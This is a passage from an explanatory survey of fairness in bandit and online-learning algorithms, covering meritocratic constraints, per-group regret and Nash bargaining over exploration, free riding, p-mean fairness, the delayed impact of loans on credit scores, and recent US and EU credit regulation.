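| 3 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | T^(3/4) | 31,623 | 100 million |
| 10 | T^(8/9) | 215,443 | 10¹⁸ |

With ten features, no lender will ever have enough applicants, because the lender competes with a policy tuned very finely to the population. Missing outcomes aren't the cause, since this part of the problem needs only the applicants' features, and the lender sees those for everyone who applies.

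That policy is also hard to defend on merit. Everyone exactly on the cut-off surface has the same expected outcome, yet the best policy may give one of them a 70% chance and another 30%, depending on which other people have similar features. The merit rule would forbid this. A lender could instead give everyone on the surface the same chance, and would then have to learn only one number rather than a whole surface. The lender would earn a little less than with the best policy under Xue and colleagues' rule, but would avoid the ten-dimensional problem.

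### What the rules take for granted

The merit rule depends on having the right model of outcomes. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* explicitly assumes an accurate mapping from features to true quality, and notes that its definition doesn't promise to correct for biased data. Suppose one type of applicant has an 85% chance of repaying, but the closest weighted sum of features gives 70%. As data accumulate, the interval narrows around 70%, and the learner confidently ranks these applicants below others who repay 75% of the time. It will then favour the others in every round, which is fair by its own estimates. The learner with auditors avoids this problem, since Bechavod's guarantees hold for any sequence of applicants and outcomes.

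Estimates of merit can also be manipulated. Zhang and Wang show that someone who tampers with a very small amount of the reward data can cause unfair decisions in a number of rounds proportional to T without changing the order of the regret. For example, if fake clicks make one of two equally good creators look slightly better, the platform may show only that one from then on. Because the two are equally good, the platform loses nothing, so a check on its earnings would not reveal the problem. Zhang and Wang's remedy is to widen the margins to allow for a total amount C of tampering, which adds about C to the regret and requires the platform to guess C in advance.

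The theorems hold even if auditors are inconsistent, but the strength of the guarantees depends on the auditors. If the panel never objects, there are no violations to count, however the lender behaves. If it objects too readily, the benchmark becomes easy to match, because the learner's regret is measured against the best policy that would have drawn no objection in any round. With 10 applicants per round, that policy must satisfy the panel on 45 pairs each time. After a million rounds and many different panels, the only policies left might be ones that treat nearly everyone alike, and low regret against those would be a weak guarantee.

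An auditor who works alone or has a veto needs to report only one unfair pair per round. Bechavod notes that each auditor on a panel that decides by majority must list every pair they object to. Otherwise, three auditors could each report a different pair and all leave out a fourth that they also consider unfair.

A written distance avoids this, but the dispute is then over which distance to use. Xue and colleagues use a plain distance between features for concreteness and allow weights. In the unweighted version, two applicants who differ only in one yes-or-no feature are at distance 1. If L is at least 1, the lender may accept one for certain and reject the other for certain, even if that feature is sex. Giving the feature a weight of zero would force the lender to treat them the same. But income, postcode and years in work also differ between groups, and each needs a weight.

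## Who bears the cost of exploration?

Regret adds up losses over everyone who arrives, so it does not show who suffered them. Two learners can have the same regret even if one spreads its losses over everyone and the other concentrates them on one group or on the first few hundred people. Most of the constraints described so far compare decisions rather than losses, so a learner can satisfy many of them while getting most of its information from one group.

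### Regret by group

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, divide the usual total regret among groups. The regret in each round is the difference in value between the best option for the person who arrives and the option the learner chose. A group's regret is the sum of these differences over the rounds in which its members arrive.

Their simplest example has two groups and three options. Picture a clinic where patients from groups A and B arrive equally often:

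| | Average benefit | Group A can take it | Group B can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Drug 2 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Drug 3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |

Individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the clinic already knows the benefits of drugs 2 and 3. Drug 1 is the worse choice for everybody, but the clinic can only find that out by giving it to some patients.

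A classical lower bound shows that a learner that does well on every problem needs about 2 log T/Δ² trials over T rounds to rule out an option that is worse by Δ. Drug 1 is worse by 0.5 for group A and by 0.7 for group B. Ruling it out for group A therefore takes 8 log T trials, or about 111 over a million rounds, and ruling it out for group B takes about 56. The 111 trials are enough to rule it out for both groups, whichever group the patients come from. The clinic minimises its total regret by running all the trials on group A, because each trial loses less there.

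The table gives the regret over a million rounds, leaving out smaller terms. The last row is a compromise explained below.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has its own clinic | 55 | 39 | 95 |
| Shared clinic, lowest total regret | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Shared clinic, bargaining solution | 41 | 20 | 61 |

In the second row, sharing a clinic saves 39, and group B gets all of it. Baek and Farias prove that this result is general when the set of options is fixed. If one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any learner with the lowest possible regret leaves that group no better off than it would be alone, apart from smaller terms.

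A learner can place most of the exploration on one group without being designed to, as a refined version of UCB does. A patient from group A gets drug 1 whenever the drug's estimate plus its uncertainty bonus is above 0.5, and a patient from group B gets it only when that sum is above 0.7. The bonus grows slowly over time and shrinks with each trial, so a patient from group A nearly always triggers a new trial before the sum gets close to 0.7. In a simulation, group B's regret stayed almost constant after about 200 rounds.

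Some problems have no such conflict. If drug 1 had an average benefit of 0.6, it would be the best drug for group A, and the clinic would learn all it needed to know about drug 1 for group B from group A's ordinary treatment.

### Bargaining over the trials

Baek and Farias treat the saving from a shared learner as something for the groups to bargain over. A group's gain is the regret it would have alone minus the regret it has now. In 1950 John Nash proved that only one way of dividing gains meets four conditions:

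- Nobody can gain more without somebody else gaining less.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- Measuring one party's gain in different units changes nothing.
- Removing divisions that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

It is the division that maximizes the product of the gains. The policy with the lowest total regret does as badly as possible by this standard, because group A gains nothing, which makes the product zero.

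If group B takes a share s of the 8 log T trials, group A's regret is 4s log T lower than if each group had its own clinic, and group B's is (2.86 − 5.6s) log T lower. The product of these gains is largest at s ≈ 0.255, so group B should take about a quarter of the trials. Group A's regret then falls by a quarter and group B's by half. Total regret is 10% above the minimum.

The PF-UCB algorithm calculates these shares from its current estimates. When a patient arrives, it looks for an available drug that has the highest optimistic value for some group. If the patient's group has taken less than its share of that drug's trials, the patient gets that drug. Otherwise, the patient gets the drug with the best estimate. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds with the three drugs, PF-UCB's total regret was 4.7% higher than the refined UCB's.

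The fraction of the total saving that the bargain gives up depends on how the groups' options overlap. For the clinic, it is 14% in the long run. Baek and Farias also generated problems in which each group had access to each of ten options with probability one half, and the median fraction fell from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with 50. When one group had access to every option and each of the others to only two, the median rose from 33% to 52% over the same range.

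Another experiment used records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between people. The learner chooses a low, medium or high dose based on features such as age, weight and two genes. The table gives regret as a multiple of log T, for patients grouped by race (labelled A, B and C) or by age.

| | Race A | Race B | Race C | Under 70 | 70 and over |
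|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 164.7 | 78.0 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 151.6 | 23.2 |
| Bargaining solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 149.3 | 29.3 |

When total regret is minimized, race C bears 90% of the regret across the three races. The bargain cuts race C's regret by about a quarter and raises the total by only 1%. Most of the shifted regret goes to race B, which still has only a third of the regret it would have alone. The paper's commentary names race B and the over-70s as the groups that benefit from the bargain, but according to its figures they are race C and the under-70s. The effect is smaller for age, which was one of the learner's features. Race was not, so patients of different races often had identical features and each one's result directly helped the others.

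These are calculations from a model that Baek and Farias fitted to the records, and they describe the long run. The records do not show how either algorithm would treat the first few thousand patients. The bargain also takes each group's options as given, so a group with access only to poor drugs still gets only poor drugs. Baek and Farias regard this as a separate unfairness, since it would remain even if the clinic knew everything.

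### When the majority's presence hurts

In the clinic, the worst that can happen to a group in the long run is to gain nothing from sharing. Over a limited run, a group can lose. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, show this with an app that directs drivers across one of two bridges. Of a million drivers:

- 950,000 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge.
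- 47,500 belong to the minority and can reach only the bottom bridge.
- 2,500 belong to the minority and can reach either.

The difference in speed between the bridges is so small that even a million journeys barely reveal which is quicker. An optimistic learner such as UCB then chooses the bridge it has tried less. When everyone uses the app, that is the bottom bridge, so the app sends the 2,500 drivers with a choice there. If the app served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge than on the top one, and would send these drivers over the top bridge. When the top bridge is quicker, the majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off.

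Raghavan and colleagues prove that when the top bridge is quicker, the minority's regret is constant without the majority and grows as √T with it. When the bottom bridge is quicker, the reverse is true. No algorithm can match the better result in both cases, because it can't determine soon enough which bridge is quicker. The harm comes purely from exploration, since the same policy, sending everyone who has a choice over the quicker bridge, is best for all of them.

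The harm is smaller than the √T rate suggests. The difference between the bridges is 1/√T, or 0.001 for a million drivers, so the 2,500 drivers lose at most 2.5 in total, while √T is 1,000. Baek and Farias also point out that the example requires the difference to shrink as the run gets longer. If the difference is fixed, the harm becomes insignificant in the long run.

Varied data can also remove it. Raghavan and colleagues study a greedy learner that updates its estimates in batches, with small random disturbances like those in Kannan and colleagues' model. On average over the problems the learner might face, the minority's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best any algorithm could achieve, whether that algorithm served everyone or only the minority.

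### Free riders

Group B in the clinic is a free rider because it learns from trials on other people that drug 1 is inferior. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, measure how much free riding helps when each party makes its own decisions, as competing drug companies do. The regret of a learner working alone grows at least as fast as log t, while a learner that watches a competent one can keep its regret below a constant.

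The free rider may not need to see the other party's results. A learner with low regret ends up choosing the best option most of the time, so the free rider can identify that option by counting the learner's choices. For instance, a bank could notice which kinds of applicant a rival keeps approving and approve the same kinds, while the rival takes all the losses from the bad loans it made while learning whom to approve.

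Free riding is harder when the best option depends on a person's features. The free rider then has to see the others' features and results, and its own features must be a combination of theirs with small weights. People unlike anyone the learner has served cannot free ride, so somebody has to explore on them or on people like them.

### The first people to arrive

Exploration also disadvantages people who arrive early for the benefit of those who arrive later. Total regret barely reflects this disadvantage. If the first 1,000 of a million patients get no benefit, the average benefit falls by only 0.1%.

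One remedy is to use an average that punishes low values. For benefits m₁ to m_T, the p-mean is

((m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p)/T)^(1/p).

The ordinary average has p = 1, and lower values of p give more weight to the people who get least. Suppose three patients can expect benefits of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8:

| p | Name | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.57 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 0.40 |
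| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.24 |
| −2 | – | 0.17 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | 0.10 |

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, work out how much harder the learner's task becomes when p is negative. Their regret is the best option's average benefit minus the p-mean, so it is a loss per person and not a total. With q for −p, k options and noise of standard deviation σ, they prove that on some problems every algorithm has a regret of at least order

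σ × √(k^max(1, q)/T).

Up to the harmonic mean, where q = 1, this is the same √(k/T) as for the ordinary average. For larger q, the loss grows faster with the number of options. The table assumes 100 options and a million people, with σ and the constants set to 1. Its last column gives the guarantee of the best earlier algorithm, which begins by trying all the options equally often.

| q | Lower bound | Earlier guarantee |
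|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |

If the best option has an average benefit of 1, a regret bound of 1 does not guarantee any benefit. With q = 3, a million people are too few for the bound to guarantee any benefit.

The proof uses a problem in which only one of the k options has any benefit. The first person has a 1 in 100 chance of getting that option, and with q = 2 that person counts 10,000 times as much in the sum as someone who is certain to get it. Later people's chances improve slowly, because the most a learner can find out in a round is proportional to its chance of picking the good option.

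### Pairing a trial with a safe choice

Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-HARE, matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. It works like this:

1. The learner puts the options in a random order. It shares out trials in proportion to 1/rank, so that with 100 options the first in the order gets 19% of the trials and the last gets 0.2%.
2. It takes people in pairs. A coin toss decides who gets the option on trial, and the other person gets the safest option known so far.
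3. An option counts as safe once the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. If several qualify, the learner uses the one with the highest lower end. Until one qualifies, both people get the option on trial.
4. When every option has had enough trials, the learner switches to UCB. With high probability, every option it then picks is at least half as good as the best.

Sharing trials unevenly helps the learner find a safe option early. If it takes 1,000 trials to show that an option is safe, the first option in the order gets them after about 5,200 trial slots, compared with 100,000 if the 100 options shared the slots equally.

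In one test, five of 200 options had average benefits between 200 and 1,000, and the rest averaged 10. The earlier algorithm gave people an expected benefit of about 25 throughout its exploration phase. Under UCB-HARE, the expected benefit rose each time the learner found a better safe option. This was a single run, but UCB-HARE also had lower regret in simulations with 50 options, averaged over 50 runs.

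The proof allows a very long paired phase, up to about 2.2 million rounds for a run of a million people with ten options and noise as large as the best option's benefit. The fairness also concerns each person's chances before the random draws. If only one option in 100 works, the first patient has a 99% chance of getting no benefit, though random ordering ensures that no option's early patients are singled out in advance.

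### Is it bad to be explored?

Sarkar and colleagues assume that no option is harmful on average, as when a clinic screens drugs for safety before a trial. Loans can fail that test. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a loan as something that raises the borrower's credit score after repayment and lowers it after a default. If repayment adds c₊ points and default removes c₋, a borrower who repays with probability ρ gains on average

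ρ × c₊ − (1 − ρ) × c₋.

Suppose a default lowers the borrower's score by twice as many points as a repayment raises it. The table shows the change in score, in units of one repayment's gain, beside the profit of the lender that earns 200 on a repaid loan and loses 500 on a default.

| Chance of repaying | Lender's average profit | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +95 | +0.55 |
| 70% | −10 | +0.10 |
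| 27.5% | −308 | −1.18 |

Exploration would help the group that the lender wrongly shut out after ten loans, which repays at 85%. If a group repays at 70%, the lender pays for the exploration and the borrowers still gain on average. Rejected applicants in the lender's group B repay at 27.5%, so of the forty who get random loans, 11 would repay a loan that the old rule denied them and 29 would end up with a default on their record. Before it explores, the lender doesn't know which row of the table applies.

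Regret by group is an unreliable measure of whom exploration harms in lending. Baek and Farias, and Raghavan and colleagues, study settings where the learner's reward matches the interests of the people it serves, and they distinguish these settings from the allocation of a scarce resource. A clinic's regret counts the harm to a patient who gets the worse drug. A lender's regret measures lost profit, including the profit lost by rejecting applicants who would have repaid. Meritocratic fairness treats being chosen as a benefit. Neither the lender's regret nor meritocratic fairness counts the harm that a default does to the borrower.

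Liu and colleagues' results also apply to exploration, because an exploratory loan affects a borrower in the same way as any other loan. As a lender accepts more of a group, the group's average score first rises and then falls, and if the lender accepts enough people, the score ends up lower than it would be with no loans. Liu and colleagues call this "active harm". A lender that maximises profit never causes active harm, as long as every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both cause it by pushing the lender to accept too many people from a small group that is less able to repay.

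If the lender underestimates a group's creditworthiness, however, a fairness constraint is more likely to help, because the lender was accepting too few of its members. Exploration likewise does the most good where the lender's estimates are too low and the most harm where they are right.

Liu and colleagues assume that a rejection leaves an applicant's score unchanged, so in their model wrongful rejections appear only as a widening gap between groups. They suggest choosing loans directly to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit, which requires knowing how loans affect scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead uses records of what happened to people after an earlier classifier's decisions. This works only for types of applicant who had some chance of a loan under that classifier. To learn about anyone else,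 the lender has to explore, and it can limit the harm by lending just below the cut-off or by making small loans.

### Choosing whom to explore by group

US credit law gives a commercial lender little room to decide by race or sex who receives exploratory loans, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids such discrimination in credit decisions. The main exception was the special purpose credit program, which let a lender design loans for an underserved group. A final rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published on April 22, 2026 bars for-profit lenders from defining these programs by certain protected traits, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* lists race, sex and religion among the traits that the rule prohibits or restricts. The rule also removes liability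 under the act for neutral policies that affect groups unequally, which would cover an exploration policy that ignores group membership but falls mostly on one group. Its effective date is July 21, 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the act. In the European Union, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of these systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider could use that permission to check whether exploration reaches every group, but the article does not authorise anyone to grant or refuse loans by group, which is a matter for EU equality law.
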